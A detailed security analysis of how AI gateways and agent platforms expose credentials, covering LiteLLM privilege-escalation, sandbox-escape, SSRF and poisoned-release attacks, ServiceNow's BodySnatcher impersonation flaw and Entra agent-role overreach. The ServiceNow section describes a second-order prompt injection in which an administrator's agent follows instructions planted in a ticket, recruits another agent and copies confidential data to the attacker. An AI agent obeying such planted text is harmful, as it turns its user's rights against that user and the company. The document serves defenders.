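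A shared check could stop Tom if it also controlled the credentials. A node would submit its request and name the credential it needed, but would not receive the key. One component would attach the key if the request's address matched the domains listed for that credential, and refuse otherwise. If a developer forgot to use this component, his node would send a request with no key and the provider would reject it, so he would notice the first time he tried the node. In n8n's design, a node whose developer forgot the check still worked normally, but it leaked keys.

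If the check were centralized, a mistake in comparing wildcards would affect every node at once instead of one. Some nodes rely on a provider's own software library, which takes the key and opens the connection itself, so n8n would have to adapt or replace those libraries. Code that opens its own connections could still bypass the check, although network-wide limits on outgoing traffic might stop it. n8n recommends network controls as the main defence against SSRF and treats its own check as an extra layer.

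Even a perfect check would only stop Tom from copying the key out of n8n. He could still use the key through n8n for anything the provider allows.

Tines, another workflow automation product, has a stricter default. According to Tines' *Domain restriction*, nobody can use a credential in an outgoing request until someone specifies where it may be sent. Before that, it works only in functions that do not expose its value, such as those that encrypt or sign data. The restriction can also limit a credential to part of a service, such as the section that handles support cases.

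Only the credential's creator, a user with permission to manage credentials or the owner of the company's Tines account can change the restriction, so someone with Tom's access could not add his own server to the list. Tines allows scripts to use a credential if the restriction names that use, but it advises caution. That seems wise, since a script that can read a key can probably send it elsewhere.

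The stricter default can break existing workflows. Tines applied it automatically only to customer accounts created on or after 17 May 2024, and older customers have to opt in. Tines advises them to try it on individual credentials before turning it on for the whole account.

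## LiteLLM: one administrator account and every stored key

AI gateways exist mainly to store keys, whereas n8n stores them as a side effect of what it does. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards requests to more than 100 model providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security firm Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments.

Suppose Harrow Freight has twelve applications that each use models from four providers. If every application has its own copy of every provider's key, Harrow has 48 copies to protect. With a gateway, it keeps four keys in one place. The gateway issues each application a virtual key that works only at the gateway, and Harrow can limit spending on a virtual key or cancel it without changing the provider's key. This is safer than scattering copies, but anyone who gains control of the gateway gets all four provider keys.

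### What the gateway stores

Obsidian Security reported three flaws in LiteLLM in 2026. Its *Breaking LiteLLM* lists the secrets an intruder on the server could obtain.

| Secret | What it gives whoever holds it |
|---|---|
| Provider keys | Use of each model provider at the company's expense |
| Master key | An administrator's rights over the gateway |
| Salt key | The means to decrypt the credentials in the gateway's database |
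| Database address and password | The database itself, including virtual keys and encrypted provider keys |
| Tool and agent credentials | Access to business applications and internal tools, if the company connects those through LiteLLM too |

LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the salt key that decrypts them is on the gateway's server. Provider keys that an operator puts in the configuration file or environment variables are not encrypted. As in the OneLogin breach, an intruder who gets onto the server can read the stored credentials.

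Prompts and responses also pass through the gateway, and any logs it keeps may contain source code, customer data and passwords that employees have pasted into a chat.

### Roles, and two layers of checks

Three of LiteLLM's roles matter here. An ordinary user can call models and create or delete their own virtual keys. An organization administrator manages one organization, which is LiteLLM's term for a group of teams on the same gateway. A gateway administrator controls the whole installation, and "administrator" alone means this role below.

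LiteLLM has separate functions for tasks such as creating a key, editing a user's record and adding a model. When a call arrives, LiteLLM should check whether the caller's role is allowed to use that function. The function should then check what the caller is allowed to do with it, such as which records and fields they can edit. Administrators skip the role check because they can use every function.

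Obsidian found several functions that relied entirely on the role check. Its researchers then found a way past that check and combined three flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control of the server. Obsidian rates the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

### A limit that could widen a key's rights

A virtual key can carry a list of the functions it may call, which is supposed to limit what a thief could do with the key. If Tom, the Harrow dispatcher, needs a key for a script that only sends prompts, its list would include only the functions needed for that.

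Near the end of its checks, LiteLLM correctly refused any call to a function that was not on the key's list. But during the earlier role check, it let a call continue if the function was on that list, even if the caller's role did not allow the function.

A LiteLLM key should be able to use only the functions that are both on the key's list and allowed by the user's role. LiteLLM's role check accepted a function that met either condition, and a later check accepted only functions on the list. Together, the checks allowed every function on the list regardless of the user's role, so whoever wrote the list decided what the key could do.

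Ordinary users, not only administrators, could write these lists. When a user created a key, LiteLLM checked that the key would belong to him but saved his list without examining it. Tom could have listed every function on the gateway, including those reserved for administrators. This flaw is CVE-2026-47101.

BerriAI, which develops LiteLLM, fixed it by letting only administrators set the list. The functions for changing a key, regenerating one and creating one for a service account had the same gap, so the complete fix took three sets of changes. n8n similarly had to add its domain limit to one component after another.

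### Users who could edit their own role

With his new key, Tom could have called the function for editing user records. LiteLLM lets people edit their own records, and it checked that the record belonged to the caller. It did not check which fields he was changing, so he could have changed his role to administrator. This flaw is CVE-2026-47102.

An ordinary user needed the flaw in key lists to reach this function, but an organization administrator's role already included it. If a company gave each department its own organization on a shared gateway, any department's administrator could therefore have taken over the gateway and obtained the other departments' credentials. BerriAI's fix checks the caller's rights over individual fields as well as over the record.

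### The administrators' code feature

LiteLLM can run guardrails, which are checks on prompts and responses. For example, a guardrail might stop employees from sending card numbers to a model provider. Administrators can write their own guardrails in Python, and LiteLLM runs them on its server. LiteLLM was supposed to run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment where code cannot reach the server's files or start other programs.

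There were two ways around the sandbox (CVE-2026-40217). LiteLLM's page for testing guardrails rejected code containing certain forbidden patterns, but X41 D-Sec, another security firm, showed that code could pass this check and then alter itself while running. Obsidian found that the function for saving a guardrail for real use did not check for forbidden patterns at all. LiteLLM also left Python's built-in functions available, which Python does by default unless a developer removes them. A saved guardrail could therefore start any program on the server and read the secrets there.

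Until version 1.82.0 restricted this feature to administrators, an ordinary user with a widened key could reach it directly. BerriAI later replaced the search for forbidden patterns with RestrictedPython, a tool that runs only a subset of Python. This is the sounder approach, because a list of forbidden patterns blocks only the tricks that someone anticipated.

Wiz reported what appears to be the same fault in the saving function, and it received a separate number, CVE-2026-59821. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* notes that exploiting it normally requires administrator rights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists scores of 7.2 (high) under CVSS 3 and 2.1 (low) under CVSS 4.0. A company that relied on the lower score would have put this repair near the bottom of its list, although an ordinary user could take over the server by combining the fault with another.

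### Sixty-five days from report to complete fix

Obsidian reported all three flaws by email on 19 February 2026. Five days later, BerriAI merged a first patch that restricted the guardrail functions to administrators. Obsidian heard nothing for weeks after the patch. It opened a public query on 26 February to ask whether its email had arrived, and asked again on 1 April.

On 9 April, BerriAI stopped ordinary users from setting the list on a key. It protected the role field the next day and replaced the sandbox on 15 April. Version 1.83.10, released on 22 April, contained the role fix and the new sandbox. Version 1.83.14 followed on 25 April, 65 days after the report, with the last of the fixes for key lists. Customers had almost seven weeks to upgrade before Obsidian published its research on 11 June.

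An attack on LiteLLM's own releases in March, described below, may explain part of the silence, since BerriAI suspended new releases while it investigated. The delay mattered more because LiteLLM's code is public. From 9 April, more than two weeks before a complete fix was available, anyone could read the first change to key lists and work out what it was meant to prevent.

### What an administrator can still do

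Upgrading stops ordinary users from becoming administrators through these flaws, but an administrator can still run code on the server because LiteLLM offers that as a feature.

Some MCP servers are small programs that run on the same machine as the application that uses them. LiteLLM lets an administrator register such a program and then starts it. LiteLLM accepts only commands on an approved list, but an approved program can start other programs. Obsidian used an approved program to gain full control of a server running LiteLLM 1.88.0, a version released well after the fixes. Both Obsidian and The Hacker News (2026) describe this as a design trade-off, not a bug.

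Administrators can also create routes that forward requests to any address. Cloud providers give each server an internal address where it can fetch temporary credentials for its service identity. According to Shriki, an administrator can point a route at that address and receive the credentials. To guard against this kind of forwarding, some cloud servers release the credentials only if the request includes a special header, but LiteLLM passes the header along. BerriAI regards the feature as working as intended, so operators have to block the gateway from contacting that address and limit the service identity's permissions.

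BerriAI's position is reasonable if the administrators also run the server, since they could read its files anyway and need some way to connect tools. It becomes a problem when a company gives the role to office staff who don't run the server. Suppose Harrow makes Joan an administrator so that she can add models and adjust budgets. She can now start a program on the server, read the salt key and the database password, and decrypt every provider key, including any that the settings page masks. A write-only field would not prevent this, because she would be reading the keys from the server.

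Obsidian advises companies to treat the role as access to the server itself and to limit who holds it. For Harrow, that means giving it only to people who are already allowed to log in to the machine, and finding a lesser role for Joan. The same caution applies to the master key, which gives whoever uses it an administrator's rights without identifying them.

Someone who controls a gateway can also alter the responses that AI agents receive through it, and so change what those agents do.

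### A redirection flaw that BerriAI fixed one layer deep

The flaws in Obsidian's chain gave an attacker control of the whole server. An older flaw, CVE-2024-6587, exposed single keys through redirected requests, the method Tom could have used against n8n. A public report described it in September 2024. A caller could include an address in an ordinary chat request, and LiteLLM would forward the request there with its own provider key attached. Version 1.44.8 fixed this by rejecting requests that contained an address.

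A request to LiteLLM consists of labelled fields, which can themselves contain further fields. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* explains that the new check covered only the outer fields. Two other functions read the address from one level down, so the check missed it. One adds a new model to the gateway, and the other is a connection test, which tries out a model's settings before anyone saves them.

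The connection test could expose more than the original flaw did. An operator can put the name of an environment variable in LiteLLM's settings instead of a key, and LiteLLM fills in the value when needed. This is good practice in a file that only the operator can edit, but LiteLLM also filled in values for names in a caller's request. A caller could name the variable containing the master key, supply the address of their own server, and receive the key there. When Zenity Labs, a security research group, tried this on version 1.74.0, the gateway sent the master key and reported a successful test.

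Zenity Labs got the same result on versions 1.81.0 and 1.82.0, so the nested variant still worked about a year and a half after the original fix. BerriAI fixed it in the 1.83 series. Version 1.83.14 rejects any request that names an environment variable. This keeps the gateway's secrets out of the request but does not seem to restrict where the request goes. Zenity Labs also advises operators to limit the addresses the gateway's server can contact.

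A stranger could use this attack on a gateway running an old version only if the operator had set no master key or had kept the example key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. If a master key was set, LiteLLM required a key before running a connection test.

### What decoy servers recorded

Zenity Labs runs honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send. Between 7 April and 1 June 2026, the honeypots received 2,721 requests of this kind from 21 network addresses. In 2,704 of them, attackers used the connection test to try to extract the master key. Another 16, all from one network address, used the original chat function, mostly to reach the cloud provider's internal credentials. The remaining request was an attempt to save a model with a false address.

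The 2,704 requests came from 19 addresses, each active on a single day and most sending exactly 159 requests. All used the same browser identification, and the stolen keys would have gone to just two collecting servers. Zenity Labs concludes that one automated tool sent the requests from changing addresses, so one person could have been running it.

The tool tried to log in with the documentation's example key, so its owner was evidently looking for careless operators. In February 2026, Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach from the internet, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example key. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), 191 of the 294 had no login set up, so they would have accepted any key. The example key was presumably the real one on the other 103 gateways, about 3.4% of all those tested.

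At the time, LiteLLM gave every caller administrator rights if the operator had not configured a login. BerriAI changed this default along with the guardrail fix, but operators who keep a published key are still exposed. According to Expert Insights, some standard installations still came with the example key set. A better design would generate a random key, as n8n does for its encryption key, or refuse to start until the operator had chosen one.

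Wiz's scan covers only gateways open to the internet. Those on internal networks may be configured better or worse, and the people who could attack them are mostly employees. Some of the 294 may also have been honeypots, which researchers often leave weak on purpose. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the gateways held working provider keys. Even so, it is much better evidence of exposure than a count of attacks, because it is a share of the gateways scanned.

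Wiz also ran its own honeypots for 90 days, imitating LiteLLM and several other AI products. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes the attackers' methods but does not count their requests. Some attackers who got onto a LiteLLM decoy queried the running LiteLLM program for the master key it held in memory, instead of searching the disk for passwords as they would on an ordinary server. This required knowing how the software is built. On decoys that accepted the example key, attackers asked the model to identify itself. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, run up usage on it or move on.

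A honeypot has no real customers and normally no valuable keys, so its records show what attackers try, but not how many working gateways they stole keys from or what they did with those keys. Zenity Labs showed in its laboratory that the captured request works on vulnerable versions, so successful thefts are likely. Honeypots also miss attackers who recognise a decoy, and they will never record an employee like Tom misusing his own company's gateway.

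### A theft from a real gateway

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway. The intruder probably got in by exploiting the gateway's own software. They first searched the server's environment variables for anything that looked like a key or password, including provider keys, the master key and the database password, and sent the results to a server they controlled.

Later he used the database password to log in to the gateway's database and copied the records of models and virtual keys. The model records could contain encrypted provider keys, which he could decrypt if his first theft included the salt key. He also installed software to mine cryptocurrency on the server and left himself a way to return.

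Microsoft does not report whether the attacker used the provider keys. He probably wanted them, because he copied LiteLLM's tables specifically, although the cryptocurrency software suggests he was after quick money and might have been content with the server's computing power.

Microsoft investigated a separate break-in involving RAGFlow, a document-search product. The intruder modified the application to send him each model provider's key when someone entered it. Encrypting stored keys cannot prevent this, because the product receives every new key as readable text.

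Microsoft recommends protecting gateways as strictly as a company's most sensitive stores of secrets. Its advice includes keeping the gateways' management pages off the internet, moving provider keys from environment variables to a dedicated secret store, and blocking outgoing traffic except to approved services. Blocking that traffic would have hindered both the intruder in this case and the connection-test attack, because each relied on the gateway's server contacting an unapproved outside server.

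### Other ways in, and the list of exploited flaws

An attacker could sometimes reach the stored keys without an account. LiteLLM checks whether a virtual key is valid by looking it up in its database. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, this lookup was vulnerable to SQL injection, so text sent in place of a key could run as a database command.

VPN Central's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild* gives the flaw, CVE-2026-42208, a score of 9.3. The security firm Sysdig saw an attacker go directly to the three tables that can hold virtual keys, provider credentials and configuration. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw.

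Another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, was in LiteLLM's handling of MCP connections. For these connections, LiteLLM accepts its own virtual keys and also OAuth tokens for an outside service, which it passes on for that service to check. When a caller's token was not a valid virtual key, LiteLLM treated it as an outside token and opened a session, even if the token was meaningless text as short as one character. The caller did not gain administrator rights but could use any tool that the company had made available to every user of the gateway, including any that could query a database.

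BerriAI fixed the MCP flaw in version 1.84.0 in April 2026. Wiz's honeypots recorded an attack using it on 7 July, ten weeks after the fix and one day before the CVE record appeared, so a company that waited for a CVE number before upgrading would still have been vulnerable.

On 2 September, CISA added this vulnerability to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. It had already listed another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in June. LiteLLM lets administrators register local MCP programs, and its function for testing a program before saving it would start any program that a logged-in caller named. Attackers who combined this flaw with one in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, did not need to log in. Microsoft thinks the intruder it investigated probably used this combination.

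The list is strong evidence that the flaws on it have been attacked, but only weak evidence that other flaws are safe. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a commercial firm that keeps its own list, added three newer LiteLLM flaws to it on 26 November.

Researchers found other ways to gain an administrator's powers in the same year. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes CVE-2026-35029, in which LiteLLM did not check whether callers changing the gateway's settings were administrators. Someone with a read-only account could add a forwarding route that sent stored credentials to an outside server. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, was still reporting warnings about this flaw in October.

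STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes a fault in an optional LiteLLM setting that kept the gateway accepting requests when its database was unavailable. LiteLLM could not look up the caller's identity in that state, so it treated the caller as an administrator. It also counted any error from its database software as a lost connection, so this could happen even while the database was running. A gateway that cannot identify a caller can reasonably accept a prompt, but it should give that caller the fewest rights.

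### Poisoned releases

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP also attacked LiteLLM's customers by publishing two malicious versions of the software, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site where developers download Python packages. According to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*, the two versions stole cloud credentials, keys and the secrets that companies use to build and release their own software.

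In its *Security Update*, LiteLLM said it suspected that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account with credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. BerriAI rebuilt its release process and issued version 1.83.0 as a safe replacement. Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations.

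Another attack followed in October, and this time the attackers started with an administrator's key. Wang (2026) gives the company's own account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May an employee had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The company quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key.

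On 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used it to enter the system. The agents there needed a token to propose changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub, a site where developers store and edit software. Someone had given them a token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub account. The attacker copied it and could then change any of the company's code. A separate account for the agents, with permission only to propose changes, would have been enough for their work and much less useful to a thief.

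With the owner's token, the attacker ran automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM's release process normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to let any two engineers approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to request the release and the other's to approve it. Wang points out that the stricter rule might not have helped, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch it off.

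LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on 21 October. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) told users the same day, in *Contained*, that it stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware ran whenever Python started, even if LiteLLM was not in use. Endor Labs found in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* that the malware also took the provider keys stored in LiteLLM.

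The company removed the release from PyPI in under two hours. By then developers and automated systems had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to Wiz's count, cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

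These attacks complicate the usual advice to upgrade at once. A company that installed every LiteLLM release within the hour could have received the October malware, which it would have avoided by waiting a day. Waiting a day would have added little risk with the MCP flaw, which Wiz first saw attackers use ten weeks after the fix. It is riskier with a flaw like the SQL injection, which anyone with network access to the gateway can exploit, but a company can take the gateway off the internet while it waits.

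## ServiceNow: impersonating an administrator through a chat integration

ServiceNow makes software that large companies use for internal requests, such as support tickets and equipment orders. It hosts many customers' installations, and other customers run their own. An administrator has access to everything on an installation, which can include health information and financial records.

In October 2025 AppOmni, a firm that secures online business software, reported that an outsider could become an administrator on a customer's ServiceNow installation through its chatbot. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). The attack began with a secret that outsiders could know, as with LiteLLM's example key, but here the attacker used it to pose as an employee.

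### One secret for every customer

Employees can talk to ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from Slack or Microsoft Teams. An integration passes their messages to ServiceNow, which has to verify that the integration is genuine and identify the employee who wrote each message.

An integration can prove that it is genuine by presenting a fixed secret, which works as its password. ServiceNow can then automatically link the sender to an employee's account, for example by email address. From then on, Virtual Agent treats the conversation as that employee's.

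Trusting the email address that the integration reports is reasonable if only the integration has the secret. Suppose Harrow Freight connects ServiceNow to Slack, and Joan is its ServiceNow administrator. Joan has already logged in to Slack, so when the integration reports a message from her email address, ServiceNow can rely on Slack's login. The address alone doesn't prove that Joan sent the message, since anyone who has corresponded with her knows it.

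ServiceNow later added integrations for AI agents through its Now Assist AI Agents application. AppOmni found that these integrations had the same fixed secret on every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it could use it against any customer. They also linked a sender to an account by email address alone, without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

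The attacker needed both faults to talk to the chatbot as Joan without her password. If Harrow had had its own secret, he could not have posed as a genuine integration, even knowing Joan's address, and if ServiceNow had required MFA, he could have used the shared secret to reach the chatbot only as an unknown outsider.

Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, told TechInformed that integrations such as Slack and Teams used the shared secret. AppOmni's report is narrower, attributing the secret to the integrations that came with the AI agents application.

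A separate secret for each customer would have stopped this attack, but someone who stole Harrow's secret could still have posed as any Harrow employee. AppOmni therefore recommends requiring MFA when ServiceNow links a sender to an account. The script that does the linking must also carry out the MFA check, so changing the setting alone is not enough.

### What the AI agent added

AppOmni considered the two faults fairly minor on their own. Virtual Agent's conversations traditionally follow fixed steps that a developer has written. At most, AppOmni could send a message to human support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account for a contractor. An attacker could not read the replies, which went to a preset address he did not control.

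AI agents let the attacker do much more. ServiceNow required a login on the interface that other companies' agents used to call its own agents. But that interface only converted each request and put it in Virtual Agent's queue. Chat integrations fed the same queue without requiring a login, so a chat message could also start an agent. The login check, like n8n's domain limit, covered only one of the routes.

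AppOmni found that an attacker could run an agent outside testing as long as the agent was active and the impersonated user had permission to run it. Companies had generally assumed that nobody could do this until the company had made the agent available in a chat.

ServiceNow supplied the application with an example agent, Record Management, that could create records in any table. Because ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, the agent could create an account and make it an administrator. In AppOmni's test, an outsider had the agent do both, then set a password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" function and logged in.

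ServiceNow had set its record-creation tool to supervised mode, which requires human approval, so the agent asked for confirmation before each change. But it asked in the same conversation where the attacker was posing as the administrator. Although the attacker couldn't see the question, he could wait a few seconds and send his approval. Approval would have helped only if it had come from someone else or through a channel the attacker didn't control.

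The impersonation was a failure of ordinary authentication, and fixing that would have stopped the attacker whatever the agent could do. He did not need prompt injection, because the agent was carrying out what looked like an administrator's request, with that administrator's rights. The agent gave him a way to use those rights from outside. A scripted chatbot that could create administrators would have been just as dangerous, but a developer would have had to write that function deliberately, whereas a tool that can create any record can create an administrator even if nobody planned for it to.

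AppOmni, which sells protection for AI agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. This overstates the AI's role, since much of the severity came from a shared password and an unchecked email address. ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) mentions only impersonation, although the record classifies the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits the agent better than the impersonation.

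Replacing the shared secret would end the impersonation, but an administrator account created earlier through the agent would still work. Costello argues that requiring employees to log in through the company's central login system would not have solved this, because the attacker could have told the agent to permit direct logins or to create a way into the data that needed no login.

### Fixes and known attacks

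AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared secret and removing the Record Management agent from customers' installations. Customers who run their own installations have to upgrade two components.

| Component | Affected versions, according to AppOmni | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents, 5.0 and 5.1 | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17 | 5.1.18 |
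| Now Assist AI Agents, 5.2 | 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API, 3.x | up to 3.15.1 | 3.15.2 |
| Virtual Agent API, 4.x | 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 4.0.4 |

The CVE record starts the affected range for Now Assist AI Agents at 5.0.26 instead of 5.0.24. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) is safer to follow because it lists every version before the fixed ones.

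AppOmni told hosted customers that they did not need to do anything. This advice may be too broad, because The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most but not all hosted installations. According to the CVE record, ServiceNow also provided updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations", and some of them may have had to install the updates themselves.

ServiceNow emailed its customers on the day of the fix but did not publish the CVE record until 12 January 2026, 74 days later. Before then, a scanner that checks for published CVE numbers would not have flagged the flaw for customers who missed the email. The Stack reports that ServiceNow kept its advisory on a customer portal and told Costello the delay was meant to give customers with their own installations time to patch. That was a good reason to delay publication, since the same secret worked everywhere.

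The flaw scored 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. ServiceNow rated the possible harm as high in every category, for its own platform and for connected systems. The score would have been 10.0 if more than a demonstration of the attack had been known.

ServiceNow found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Two days after the CVE record appeared, CISA also recorded no exploitation. ServiceNow's statement is better evidence because the company could examine the installations it hosts.

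Even so, an attack could be hard to spot. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether someone was impersonating the user. He suggests checking whether an administrator's requests came from an unusual network address, and whether an agent has created an account with an outside email address.

He also said all ServiceNow customers had been at risk because they all had the example agent. According to AppOmni's report, however, the agent came with the AI agents application, so customers without that application were not exposed to the attack he demonstrated.

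Customers can still build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. AppOmni advises them to review new agents before deploying them and to deactivate those they no longer need. ServiceNow can list agents unused for more than 90 days.

### A ticket that borrows its reader's rights

In November 2025, before BodySnatcher became public, AppOmni described another way to misuse ServiceNow's agents, in which the attacker used their own low-privilege account and did not impersonate anyone.

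Costello created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for any AI agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one. If the agent could not do this, it was to find another agent that could.

An administrator then used an agent that reads and summarizes tickets. AppOmni found that this agent followed the hidden instructions and had the Record Management agent copy the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where he could read it. In other tests, more elaborate instructions led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. On an installation that could send email, agents could also send data out of the company.

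AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection because the attacker leaves text for a model to read later, while it is working for someone else. By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the rights of the person who starts them, which stops an ordinary employee from using an agent to exceed his own rights. This protection fails when an administrator's agent follows instructions in someone else's ticket. The agent is then a confused deputy, acting for whoever wrote the ticket with the administrator's rights.

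Under Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, the agent would have had only the author's rights while it processed his text. That would have stopped the test attack, because the author could not read the confidential ticket. But the rule could also disrupt ordinary work. For example, an agent that compares a new ticket with similar older ones would fail whenever the new ticket's author was not allowed to read them.

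Three default settings let the agents find each other:

- The default language model supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find and use another. The alternative, from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, supported it too.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if a company made them available in the same chat assistant.
- ServiceNow marked an agent as discoverable when a company published it.

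According to AppOmni, the November attack works only if the agents' tools can act without human approval. The three default settings to which The Hacker News (2025) attributed the attack are therefore not sufficient. The record-creation tool in the BodySnatcher test was set to require approval, so a company may have to relax a setting before the November attack succeeds.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. Its position has some merit, because customers buy these agents partly so that they will work together, and they can change every setting involved. But AppOmni found that administrators often did not realize that ServiceNow had grouped their agents, so it is hard to say that they accepted the risk. Agents that handle support tickets also normally read text from people with fewer rights.

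### Settings that limit what an agent can do

Supervised mode is more useful here than it was against BodySnatcher, because the agent's request for approval goes to the real administrator. If Joan asks for a summary of one ticket and the agent asks permission to copy a different one, she has a chance to notice. She may still approve the request without reading it if she gets dozens a day. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for tools that can change records or send email.

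Another setting can override supervised mode and let all of an agent's tools run without approval. The Hacker News advises customers to disable this setting. ServiceNow leaves it off by default, so most customers only need to check that nobody has turned it on.

Companies can also put the agent that reads tickets in a different team from the agent that changes records, so that the first cannot recruit the second. According to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, administrators can switch off the discoverable setting for individual agents. Neither measure helps if a single agent both reads tickets and has powerful tools.

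The person who builds an agent can limit which of the user's roles it inherits. ServiceNow calls this role masking or role filtering. Harrow's ticket agent could then handle tickets but not manage accounts, even when Joan runs it, so it couldn't make anyone an administrator. It might still be able to copy a confidential ticket, because reading tickets is part of its work.

ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists role masking as on by default. But if the setting is missing from an installation, role masking is off and agents inherit all of the user's roles. ServiceNow rates this as a medium risk and tells customers to make sure the setting exists.

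An agent can instead run under its own service identity, which ServiceNow calls an AI user, so its rights stay the same whoever starts it. This protects Joan's wider rights from a malicious ticket, but only if the AI user has few rights of its own. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* suggests using an AI user when an agent needs more rights than the employee who starts it. That employee could then gain rights by giving the agent instructions.

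ServiceNow also lets companies restrict who may start an agent. Since its Australia release, new installations refuse access to any agent that has no access rule, while upgraded installations keep the older, more permissive behaviour unless an administrator changes it. These rules would not have prevented the ticket attack, because the administrator was allowed to start the agent.

ServiceNow offers a filter, Now Assist Guardian, that checks the language model's input and output for signs of prompt injection. Costello had ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on throughout his tests, but the agents still followed the instructions in the ticket.

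## Microsoft Entra: an administrator role for AI agents that reached other applications

An AI user in ServiceNow is a service identity inside one product, while an account in Microsoft Entra ID can have rights in many systems. Entra ID is a directory service that many companies use to hold accounts for the whole company and check logins to email, cloud servers and other applications. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026), a report from the identity security firm Silverfort, showed that an administrator role created for AI agents also let its holder take over the service identities of unrelated applications.

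Unlike read-back and redirection, this attack did not depend on obtaining a saved secret, because the attacker could add a new one.

### How agents get accounts in Entra

An ordinary application has two kinds of record in Entra. The application object defines the application, including what it may need to access. The service principal is the application's identity in one company's directory and holds its rights there. According to Microsoft, an application used by many companies has one application object, in its developer's directory, and a separate service principal in each company's directory.

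Microsoft Entra Agent ID extends this arrangement to AI agents. It left preview in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Each agent gets an account called an agent identity, which Microsoft describes as a service principal with an "agent" subtype.

Unlike an ordinary service principal, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials for all the agents created from it. To log in an agent, the software running it presents the blueprint's credential and receives a token for that one agent. It then exchanges this token for another that carries the agent's name and rights and that the target system accepts. Anyone with a blueprint's credential can therefore act as every agent under it.

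The number of these accounts is likely to grow quickly. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported in November 2026 that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, creates an identity for every new agent, and that customers cannot opt out.

### The role and its documented scope

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for managing AI agents' accounts. Topedia's *New Microsoft Entra ID admin roles for SharePoint and Copilot Agent Administrators* (2025) covered the role that November. Microsoft's description said the role was for managing all aspects of agents, including their blueprints, service principals and user accounts, and did not mention other applications.

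Topedia also noticed that the permissions listed for the role did not match this description. They seemed meant for someone who reviews employees' access and manages groups. A customer who read the list at the time would have learned little about what the role allowed.

Microsoft's documentation classified the role as privileged, but Entra's administration pages did not label it that way. Silverfort warned that companies might therefore assign it with less scrutiny, and Microsoft agreed to correct the label.

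Companies had another reason to think the role was fairly safe. Microsoft does not allow agents to hold the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, which controls the whole directory. Ordinary service principals can hold that role. An administrator who could manage only agents should therefore have been less dangerous than one who managed ordinary applications.

### Becoming the owner, then adding a credential

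In Entra, an account's owner is a user or service principal responsible for running it. For agent accounts, Microsoft lists managing credentials and adding further owners among an owner's powers. Silverfort found that a holder of the Agent ID Administrator role could take over a service principal in three steps:

1. He made himself an owner of the service principal. Entra allowed this even if the service principal had nothing to do with an agent.
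2. As its owner, he added a new credential to it. Entra had refused this step before he became an owner.
3. He logged in as the service principal with the new credential and had all its rights.

Encrypting the application's original credential or displaying it as dots would not have helped. The original credential also kept working, so the application would have run as usual and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

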